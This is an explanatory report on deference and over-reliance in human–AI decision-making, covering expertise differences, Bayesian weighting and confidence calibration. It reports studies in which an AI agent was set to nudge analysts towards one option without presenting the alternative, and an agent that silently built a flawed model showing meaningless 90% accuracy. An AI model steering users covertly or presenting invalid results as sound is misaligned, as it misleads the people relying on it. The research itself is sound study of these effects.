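Experience did not clearly protect the analysts in Anthropic's trial. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the effect was not reliably smaller among participants with more research experience, higher self-rated expertise, more education or less trust in AI.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference between less and more experienced analysts. KIberblick reports that just under a third of participants, or about 16 people, had at most two years' experience in analysis, while the other 34 had more. Even if their decisions were independent, a gap of around ten percentage points in how often the two groups followed the agent could have gone undetected. All the participants were also new to the farming problem. An agricultural economist with firm views on how to measure farm productivity might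 have resisted the agent more.

The results also depend on the set-up. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. The agent was also instructed to take a side, but an agent without such instructions is not neutral either. KIberblick reports that one such agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. In ordinary use, analysts who use the same agent might all be pushed in the same direction, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation when much of it came from one source.

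AI help also had benefits. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An analyst who refused the agent's help to protect her independence might well have produced worse work.

### Why this is deference and not automation bias

Automation bias in the strict sense and over-reliance both involve an error. The formulas for over-reliance can't be applied to Anthropic's trial because they require classifying both the advice and the answers as right or wrong. An analyst who weighted every farm equally because the agent suggested it had made a defensible choice, and she would probably have made a different defensible choice if the coin had landed the other way.

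This is better called deference, which means letting someone or something else settle a question that is yours to decide. The trial could measure deference without a right answer because coin flips decided which option each agent favoured. Any consistent difference between analysts whose agents favoured one option and analysts whose agents favoured the other must therefore come from the agents.

When two options really are equally good, an analyst can reasonably take the agent's suggestion, since she loses nothing and saves time. But the options in the trial could lead to opposite recommendations, and a client who pays for an expert's judgement may expect the expert to have weighed them. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who only looks for errors would miss this deference, because no single decision is wrong.

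These mistakes are not always clearly distinct from automation bias. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and many participants never asked. This resembles an omission error, because participants overlooked something that the system did not bring up. If the cooperative had cared mainly about costs, yield per hectare might have been a plainly worse measure than yield per unit of cost, and in that case following the agent would have been ordinary over-reliance.

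Experts were more cautious in a data-analysis study that did contain a definite error. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals with varying data-science skills had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, all using the same AI agent. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated. When asked to do the whole task at once, the agent tended to invent a stand-in for leaving from the same data it then used to make the predictions. The resulting model appeared at least 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless.

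Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 submitted one with this flaw. Experts more often broke the task into parts, questioned assumptions and reviewed the agent's output critically, while novices more often left important decisions to the agent. The experts' caution took time, and they tended to finish less of the task. Participants who delegated more to the agent got further in the 30 minutes, but their solutions were more often invalid. Ma and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses for larger studies, and having to think aloud may have made some participants more careful than usual.

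## Why do junior and senior analysts respond differently to the same output?

Some of the difference between junior and senior analysts isn't bias. An analyst who is often wrong has good reason to follow an AI that is usually right, while a more accurate analyst has less to gain from doing so. Other possible causes are how well analysts can check an output, how much they trust themselves, how much time and effort checking takes, and who takes the blame for a mistake.

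### What a rational analyst would do

Suppose the junior analyst classifies 65% of alerts correctly, the senior analyst 85% and the AI 80%. Suppose also that malicious and harmless alerts are equally common and that errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to be wrong on the alerts that an analyst gets wrong.

With only two possible answers, either the analyst or the AI must be right when they disagree. The AI is right and the junior wrong on 28% of alerts (0.80 × 0.35), while the junior is right and the AI wrong on 13% (0.65 × 0.20). The AI is therefore right in 68% of its disagreements with the junior (28 of every 41), but in only 41% of those with the senior (12 of every 29).

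Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the general rule, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. The best way to combine yes-or-no votes is to weight each voter by the log-odds of being right:

weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

When two voters disagree, the one with the larger weight should win, and the difference between the weights determines the odds that it is right. The AI's weight exceeds the junior's by 0.77, so the odds that the AI is right are about 2.2 to 1, which is again a probability of 68%.

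| | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's weight | 0.62 | 1.73 |
| AI's weight | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Disagreements per 100 alerts | 41 | 29 |
| AI right when they disagree | 68% | 41% |
| Best policy | Always follow the AI | Always keep own answer |
| Accuracy under that policy | 80% | 85% |

A junior who followed this policy would look extremely biased. He would accept all 20 wrong outputs in every 100 and give up 13 correct answers. The senior would agree with only three wrong outputs, the ones where she had made the same mistake. A researcher who counted only wrong advice would report that the junior accepted 100% of it and the senior 15%, although neither analyst could do better without more information.

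Accuracy varies from alert to alert, so neither policy should be absolute. If the senior is right only 60% of the time on a certain type of alert and the AI is still right 80% of the time, she should follow the AI on those alerts. A junior who recognises a pattern he nearly always gets right should keep his own answer.

Most alerts in practice are also harmless. If only 10% are malicious and the AI flags one that the junior thinks is harmless, the chance that it is malicious is about 19%, assuming that each is as accurate on malicious alerts as on harmless ones. The junior might still escalate it, because a missed attack usually does more harm than a wasted hour.

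### When people and AI make the same mistakes

Human and AI errors are rarely independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on questions about, for example, factual accuracy, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same tendency in forecasting, strong on one dataset and modest on another.

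Shared errors don't change which analyst should follow the AI. However much the errors overlap, the AI is right and the junior wrong on 15 more alerts per 100 than the reverse, because the AI is right on 80 and the junior on 65. But at a correlation of 0.41, the junior and the AI would disagree on about 25 alerts instead of 41, and the AI would be right in 80% of those disagreements. It would be right in 36% of its disagreements with the senior. The senior would also agree with about nine of the AI's 20 wrong outputs instead of three. A researcher who counted only wrong advice would therefore find a smaller gap between two perfectly rational analysts, because the junior would still agree with 100% of it while the senior would agree with 44% instead of 15%.

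Correlated errors also make agreement between the junior and the AI less reassuring. An answer they share is right 88% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time with the correlation, which is no better than the AI's answer alone.

Analysts become overconfident when they combine their own certainty with an AI's as if the two were based on separate evidence. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a login is malicious because of its foreign address, and the AI's estimate is 80% because of the same address. If she treats the two estimates as independent, she will end up at about 90%, when the right figure may be closer to 80%.

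Professional radiologists seem to make this mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions helped when the radiologists were unsure but made them worse when they were confident. In the statistical model that best fitted their answers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues show that only the second error, which counts the same evidence twice, can make advice harmful on its own. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked.

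*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit of the AI's advice. This depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, the advice helps even someone who double counts. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes decisions worse, but a strong enough one still helps. When it is high, a person using the AI never does better than the better of the two working alone. A senior analyst who has read the logs closely probably has more overlap with an AI summary of them than a junior who has skimmed them, so double counting may be more of a danger for the senior analyst.

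People's errors may also become more alike once they see the AI's answers. On the questions that one model got wrong, the majority answer among Shi and colleagues' raters was right 37% of the time without that model's suggestions and 21% of the time with them. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences may account for part of the drop.

### Wrong beliefs about who is more accurate

Analysts seldom know that they are right 65% of the time or that the AI is right 80%. Berend and Kontorovich point out that when accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for every possible set of accuracies.

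People can estimate an adviser's accuracy from how often it agrees with them. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models expert voting mathematically, and its judges estimate accuracy this way. In the worked example with independent errors, the junior analyst and the AI agree on 59% of alerts. If he knows that his own accuracy is 65%, he can correctly calculate that the AI's is 80%. But if he believes he is right 85% of the time, the same rate of agreement implies that the AI is right only 63% of the time. He will then keep all his own answers and be right 65% of the time, when following the AI would have made him right 80% of the time.

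The senior can make the opposite mistake and underrate herself. She and the AI agree on 71% of alerts. If she thinks she is right only 75% of the time, she will conclude that the AI is right 92% of the time and follow it whenever they disagree, which lowers her accuracy from 85% to 80%. An overconfident junior and an overly modest senior would therefore reverse the usual pattern. The pattern mostly holds in experiments, which suggests that people have at least a rough idea of their own skill, or that something other than beliefs about accuracy causes the pattern.

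### Ability to check the output

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found that advanced breast-imaging residents had less confidence than early-stage residents in the AI's wrong estimates but more confidence in its right ones, with a median of 5 out of 5 against 4. General scepticism about AI can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the advanced residents' confidence in right and wrong estimates alike.

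The early-stage residents had trouble judging the cases. When the AI correctly rated a malignant case as high-risk, they recommended the right next step 92% of the time but put the findings in the right category only 44% of the time. It seems that many of them reached the right action without being able to classify the case themselves, which left them little to check the AI against.

These ratings may partly reflect agreement, since a resident who had already reached a conclusion would be inclined to trust an estimate that matched it. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also note that they measured accuracy, not reasoning, so they can't distinguish a careful second look from a quick dismissal. The pathologists described earlier gave the AI less weight the more experienced they were, and may have been discounting it more generally.

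Willingness to follow an AI and ability to judge it can change separately, so it is easy to mistake a change in one for a change in the other. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how the advice was presented affected how often people agreed with the AI, but did not detectably improve their ability to override it when it was wrong. More agreement still raised accuracy, because the AI was right on 75% of trials.

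An AI's answers are harder to check when the problem is more complex. In a small pilot, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86% of participants felt able to verify an AI's answer to a simple problem, but only 59% felt able to do so for a complex one. If senior analysts find fewer problems complex, they will feel able to check the AI's answers more often, though they may still miss errors.

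### Self-confidence

People who are sure of their first answer are much less likely to abandon it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's answer. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, students adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 35.9% of the time when it was highest. Each extra point of confidence was associated with roughly 42% lower odds of switching, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right.

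That adjustment means the confident students were not just holding on to better answers. On average they rated their confidence at 3.7 out of 5 while solving only 37% of the puzzles unaided, and the screen showed them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Cohen and colleagues warn that resisting advice is useful only when the advice is wrong. They ran this analysis after the fact, and all their participants were students, so it shows that confidence is associated with reliance, but not that confidence explains the difference between juniors and seniors.

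A much larger experiment had a similar result. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then saw a sometimes incorrect recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Before the main task, everyone did five practice rounds, with feedback after each one. People who got none of the practice rounds right later changed their answer in over 25% of the rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right.

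Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, which is reasonable. The average score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing, so luck probably accounts for most of the differences in score. Lucky participants seem to have trusted themselves more without being much better at the task.

The high scorers also switched more often when the AI was described as having "undergone extensive testing" (about 20% of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (16%). The description made little difference for low scorers.

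Senior analysts are likely to feel more capable than junior ones, whatever their measured skill. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines systems that withhold advice on some cases, which leaves users with more of the mental work. It names perceived expertise as the main reason experienced people refuse advice. Refusing advice may then make them more confident still. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who chose to decline AI advice became more confident in their own performance, and more so than people whom the researchers had randomly assigned to get none. An analyst who rarely learns how her cases turned out could keep refusing advice and gaining confidence for years.

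*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review, cites evidence that people whose self-confidence better matches their actual skill rely on AI more rationally. It also cites an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations made people more confident in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### The cost of checking

A junior analyst may skip a check because it takes too long given the chance of catching an error. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 alerts. A junior needs 20 minutes to check an alert and catches half of the errors, while a senior needs five minutes and catches nine in ten. If both check every alert, the junior spends 200 minutes for each error caught and the senior about 28. Under the same deadline, the junior would check less even if both were equally conscientious.

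AI-written text makes the imbalance worse. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that readers of scientific writing can easily see whether a text is plausible but not whether it is reliable, so each reader has to reconstruct the reasoning to check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. It also describes a study of 22 professional analysts who first looked at what the AI had done, and examined whether the results made sense only if something looked wrong. An analyst who can't recognize when something looks wrong may never examine whether the results make sense.

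The time it takes to check an output is therefore a plausible cause of the expertise gap, but there is little direct evidence for this. A proper test would give juniors and seniors the same outputs and vary how long a check takes. If checking time is the main cause, the gap should shrink when everyone can check almost instantly.

### Who takes the blame

Accountability may make a senior analyst who signs off on a report check it more carefully, because her name is on it. It may also make a junior analyst feel safer following the tool, since a mistake the AI also made is easier to excuse than one he made by overruling it.

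This second motive could be strong. If analysts are blamed twice as much for a mistake made against the AI's advice as for one made by following it, an analyst who wants to avoid blame should follow the AI whenever it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. In the worked example, the AI has a 41% chance of being right when it disagrees with the senior, so even she would follow it. However, the comparisons of juniors and seniors described so far did not vary who would answer for an error, so the role of accountability remains a guess.

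### Less expert investors moved further towards the AI

The log-odds model requires a right answer, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) studied advice on a question that had none. The 240 participants ranked three drug-company stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. Market data and written arguments supported several different rankings. The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, in rotation, so it did not depend on which stock was better.

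By their own rating, 152 participants were beginner or intermediate investors and 88 were advanced or expert:

| | Lower expertise | Higher expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 52.0% | 38.6% |
| Average movement towards the AI's ranking | 1.40 | 0.96 |
| How influenced they felt (1–7) | 5.14 | 4.29 |
| Gain in confidence (on a 0–100 scale) | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| How right they thought the AI was (1–7) | 5.41 | 5.39 |

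Swapping two neighbouring stocks to match the AI counts as 2 points of movement, so the gap of 0.44 is equivalent to about one in five more of the less expert participants making such a swap. The differences in felt influence and confidence remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the first two differences did not. The analysis was exploratory, and participants rated their own expertise, so the ratings may reflect self-confidence as much as knowledge.

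In the last row, both groups thought the AI equally right, and the more expert group rated it higher on moral trust but moved less towards its ranking. The experienced investors probably had firmer reasons for their first ranking, since a low opinion of the AI can't explain the difference. There was no correct ranking, so moving towards the AI here is deference and can't count as over-reliance.

### Knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of the task

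In the log-odds model, an analyst needs to know her own accuracy and the AI's. Experience of the task raises her own accuracy. Knowledge of AI should mainly help her estimate the AI's accuracy, such as when a language model is likely to invent a detail. Task experience and knowledge of AI need not go together, as Gor and colleagues found with their quiz teams.

Horowitz and Kahn tested how knowledge of AI affects reliance. They scored each participant on an index that gave 40% of the weight to familiarity (such as having read about AI in the news), 40% to experience (such as programming or using AI applications) and 20% to two quiz questions. Their theory was that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overestimate both it and their understanding of it, and people who know a lot see its limits. The relationship should then be a curve that rises and falls. The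 estimated chance of switching after AI advice fits that shape:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

A straight line fitted to these data would hide most of the effect, because the rise and the fall would partly cancel out. If the curve reflects cause and effect, a short AI course could increase switching among people who start with no background.

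The fall at the highest scores is less certain than the table suggests. The curve for the combined index, calculated from the published coefficients, falls to 16% only at a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest recorded score, it gives about 19%, close to its starting value. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so few had high scores. The raw averages do fall after the middle scores, which suggests that the curve does bend downward, even if its values at the highest scores are uncertain.

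The switching rate is also an imperfect measure of automation bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer after advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. They calculated the rate over all rounds with advice, including those where the AI agreed with the participant. Knowledge of AI may also have helped participants make better switches. Among those with low practice scores, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

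The high scorers were members of the public, not senior analysts, and most participants could barely do the task better than chance. Because the index doesn't measure skill at identifying aircraft, a programmer who can't tell one fighter jet from another could score near the top, and a veteran aircraft spotter who has never used AI would score near the bottom.

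## What does a confidence indicator tell the user, and does it improve decisions?

A confidence indicator gives an analyst an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right in each case, which she needs to decide whether to follow it. People accept more advice when the stated confidence is high than when it is low. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how well the indicator separates right outputs from wrong ones, and with current language models that varies greatly from task to task.

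### Where the number comes from

A classifier, which sorts cases into fixed categories, computes a probability for each category. The interface can show all of these probabilities or just the highest one.

A language model also computes probabilities, but for the next word or piece of a word. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) converted these into a certainty score for an AI fact-checker, based on how evenly the model's probability was split between "True" and "False". That score is not the chance that the verdict is right, but a user can't tell this from the screen. One screen showed the verdict "False" with 31% certainty. If the AI had only a 31% chance of being right, it should have answered "True".

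Developers of commercial models often hide these probabilities. A designer can instead ask the model the same question several times, which multiplies the cost, and use the share of matching answers as the score. Eight matching answers out of ten would give a score of 80%.

Asking the model how confident it is takes only one run and works with any model, but ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, warn that the number may partly reflect how the question was phrased. However, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research on models trained with human feedback in which stated confidence was more reliable than the underlying probabilities.

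### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence score is well calibrated if outputs marked 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort outputs into groups by confidence, called bins, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

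In this invented example, an AI labels 100 alerts and gets 80 right:

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of alerts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points | 2.0 |
| **All** | **100** | **80** | **80%** | | **ECE = 7.5 points** |

The AI's average confidence is 83.5%, only 3.5 points above its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is larger because the AI is overconfident in the top two bins and underconfident in the bottom one, and these errors partly cancel in the average.

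ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If a researcher merged the bottom two bins, the combined bin would have an average confidence of 72% and an accuracy of 70%, and the ECE would fall to 3.5 points even though the AI had not changed.

A confidence score can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) without being useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a constant score equal to the AI's overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. If an AI judged 80 of 100 alerts correctly and marked every one "80%", its score would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which alerts to check.

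Researchers therefore also measure how well the score ranks outputs. A common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AI in the example gets 0.66.

Even this mediocre score could help. Suppose an analyst is right on 85% of alerts, whatever the AI's confidence. If she follows the AI when its confidence is 95% and otherwise keeps her own answer, she will be right on 87.5% of alerts. But an analyst who is right on 75% of alerts, and who takes the scores literally, would also follow the AI when its confidence is 80%. The AI is right on only 70% of those 30 alerts, so following it would lose her 1.5 correct answers on average.

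### How well calibrated are current language models?

Language models are overconfident on average. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

The average hides a strong effect of difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed how long a person would live and stated their confidence that the guess was within a given margin. For a one-year margin, their confidence averaged 34%, but the true chance of success was about 10%. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, possibly because difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence.

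Newer models have improved on some tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, had to spot AI-generated portraits, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by only 0.1 points (*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, 2026). Some models tested a month earlier were overconfident by more than 20 points. On a chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1% (Sánchez, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, 2026).

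A version of the same model was poorly calibrated on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it choose open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimate its chance of solving each one. For the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). The model made these estimates before attempting the problems, so they are not directly comparable with confidence in a finished answer. The estimates still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.71. It solved 24% of the problems it had rated at 75% or higher and 7% of the rest.

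In other tests, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models an authorship task. Only one, Claude Fable 5, was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Three were more confident when they were wrong. Stated confidence was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

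Many models use only a few high numbers to report their confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three small open models and found that fewer than 5% had confidence scores below 50%. Most of the wrong answers had high scores too.

In ConfidenceBench, 15 models answered 200 multiple-choice questions. Five had worse confidence scores than a model that guesses at random and always states 25%. The best two did about as well as a human volunteer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, but those two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, had the same calibration score to three decimal places.

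A model that is calibrated on test questions may not be calibrated on a security team's alerts. Developers' reports offer little help, since *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) surveyed the technical reports for major models and found that the last to include calibration curves was GPT-4's. To check, the team would have to record the model's confidence on past alerts and compare it with what turned out to be true.

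### Percentages, words, symbols and testing history

People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

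Confidence labels in words avoid the false precision of numbers but are just as ambiguous. Researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. Hedged wording such as "I'm not sure, but" can also make people cautious about everything. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without improving their accuracy.

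In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), people made decisions from a forecast that gave both a numerical probability and the forecaster's confidence. The confidence level changed their decisions even though they had the probability, most strongly when the probability left the decision close. It mostly made little difference whether the confidence was shown in words or symbols. A red, amber or green mark is also a label with three levels, so it probably works in much the same way, although colour may attract more attention.

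Warren, Eser and colleagues compared several formats for confidence indicators in an experiment with 5,151 people, including labels, percentages, bubbles and confident or hedged language. The indicators had small effects on how people rated a chatbot's answer, and these effects vanished once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, so it can't show which format best prevents errors.

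A statement about a tool's testing history, by contrast, is the same for every case, so it can help a user decide how much to rely on the tool overall but not which outputs to trust. Such a statement swayed some participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment. Experience of the tool's accuracy may matter more than any label. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites research by Rechkemmer and Yin in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance of advice more than the AI's stated confidence did.

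### Do people make better decisions?

The clearest evidence that confidence scores influence people comes from the fact-checking experiment, in which 208 members of the public chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Warren and colleagues balanced the cases so that high certainty was no more common with right verdicts than with wrong ones, which meant the scores could not help participants tell which verdicts were right. Participants still used the verdict more often when certainty was high (63% of cases) than when it was low (47%).

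The users separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the certainty score did, probably because they could open the evidence on the same screen. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. They reported using the evidence in 68% of decisions and the certainty score in 31%.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) tested how people use AI advice depending on whether the AI's confidence matched its accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on half of the puzzles. They called its confidence calibrated when right advice had a high label or wrong advice a low one, and miscalibrated when the labels were reversed.

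| | Calibrated (8 puzzles) | Miscalibrated (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy after advice | +20 points | +2 points |
| Automation bias index | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias index | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The automation bias index, as in the eardrum study, compares how often people gave up a right answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. The conservatism index compares how often people kept a wrong answer despite right advice with how often they corrected it. On either index, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common. By these measures, wrong advice misled people more when it was labelled high confidence than when it was labelled low, though they still mostly kept their right answers. Low confidence labels on right advice did more harm, because people then mostly kept their wrong answers.

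The gap between 20 points and 2 exaggerates what good calibration could achieve, because in the calibrated cases the label always showed whether the advice was right. With a real, well-calibrated AI, some low-confidence outputs are right and some high-confidence outputs are wrong.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were miscalibrated. A simpler explanation is that they followed the labels. All the wrong advice had a low-confidence label in the calibrated cases and a high-confidence label in the miscalibrated ones, so the automation bias figures for "calibrated" and "low confidence" are identical, as are those for "miscalibrated" and "high confidence". The puzzles also differed between conditions and came in a fixed order, which may explain some of the difference in automation bias.

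Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, diagnose breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was about 81% accurate. In the first round with AI advice, the clinicians saw only its diagnosis, and in later rounds they also saw its probabilities.

When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, the clinicians agreed with it 0.19 points less on a five-point scale than when they saw no score. They also trusted it less and took longer to reach a diagnosis. The low scores may have made them more cautious, as designers hope, but the AI's scores were probably lower for images that were hard for people too, and the clinicians might have hesitated over those without a score.

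Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence made the clinicians less accurate, which they attribute to over-reliance. The evidence for this is doubtful. Accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points lower with low confidence (p = 0.675). It would be strange if only the much smaller difference were statistically significant, so the p-values may have been swapped. If so, the significant fall in accuracy was in the low-confidence cases, where harder images could explain it.

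More caution doesn't help a person who can't do better than the AI. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people struggled with the same cases the AI was unsure about, so decisions did not improve. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), schedulers felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast showed its uncertainty, but their confidence was unrelated to how well they did the task.

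### People's self-confidence moves towards the AI's

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. In the middle stage, they gave their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%.

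Participants' average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to 80.4% while they worked with the AI. After they stopped working with it, their average confidence moved back slightly but stayed closer to 80.4% than it had been at the start. Some participants who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI did not raise everyone's confidence.

Participants were right only about 64% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve. During the AI stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to the AI's confidence made their calibration worse. At the start, the more accurate participants were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this relationship was not detectable in the later stages.

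This matters because people use their self-confidence to decide when to overrule the AI. Among participants advised by the AI, those with worse-calibrated self-confidence rejected correct advice more often and made less accurate final decisions. They also accepted wrong advice less often, as would be expected if they had become overconfident.

The effect was smaller among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right, and by the last stage it was no longer statistically significant. Many analysts wait weeks to find out whether they were right, if they ever do, so they may be more susceptible to the effect.

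The final stage came straight after the others in a session of about half an hour, so how long the change lasts is unclear. Every participant also saw an AI with the same average confidence, so practice may explain some of the change. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a more or less confident AI and check whether their self-confidence moved in different directions.

### Confident errors

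A confidence indicator can't help analysts catch the errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the calibration example, five of the AI's 20 errors were among the 50 alerts marked 95%. Even with perfect calibration, two or three of those 50 alerts would still have been wrong.

An AI often makes these errors because it has no sign that anything is wrong. If the AI in the opening example misread the login address as belonging to the company's VPN, it would base its confidence on the same misreading. Running the model ten times would not help if it misread the address every time, since ten matching answers would give a score of 100%.

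The indicator may also make people more likely to accept such an error, as high-confidence labels on wrong advice did in the logic-puzzle experiment. People who treat high confidence as proof that someone has already checked the answer have no reason to check it themselves.

The indicator still helps an analyst choose which alerts to check. If she has time to check 50 of the 100 alerts and picks them at random, she will check about ten of the 20 errors. If she instead checks every alert marked below 95%, she will check 15. But she will never check the other five errors, which are the ones she will feel surest about. She could set aside some of her time for random checks of high-confidence alerts, which would also show her how often those alerts are wrong.

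## Do junior and senior analysts respond differently to the same confidence indicator?

Only a few experiments have shown the same confidence indicator to people with different levels of expertise, and their results are mixed. A label about an adviser's testing swayed military cadets more than members of the public. Withholding some of an AI's advice seems to have kept self-rated experts, but not other people, more willing to accept the rest. Maps of an AI's uncertainty raised trust most among junior doctors. None of these experiments compared junior and senior analysts' errors with and without a calibrated confidence score.

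### West Point cadets and a label about testing

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. As before, participants could change their answer after receiving advice, and a label described the AI or human adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

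The cadets were much better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public got 52%. The two groups also responded differently to the label:

| Changed their answer when the adviser was | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

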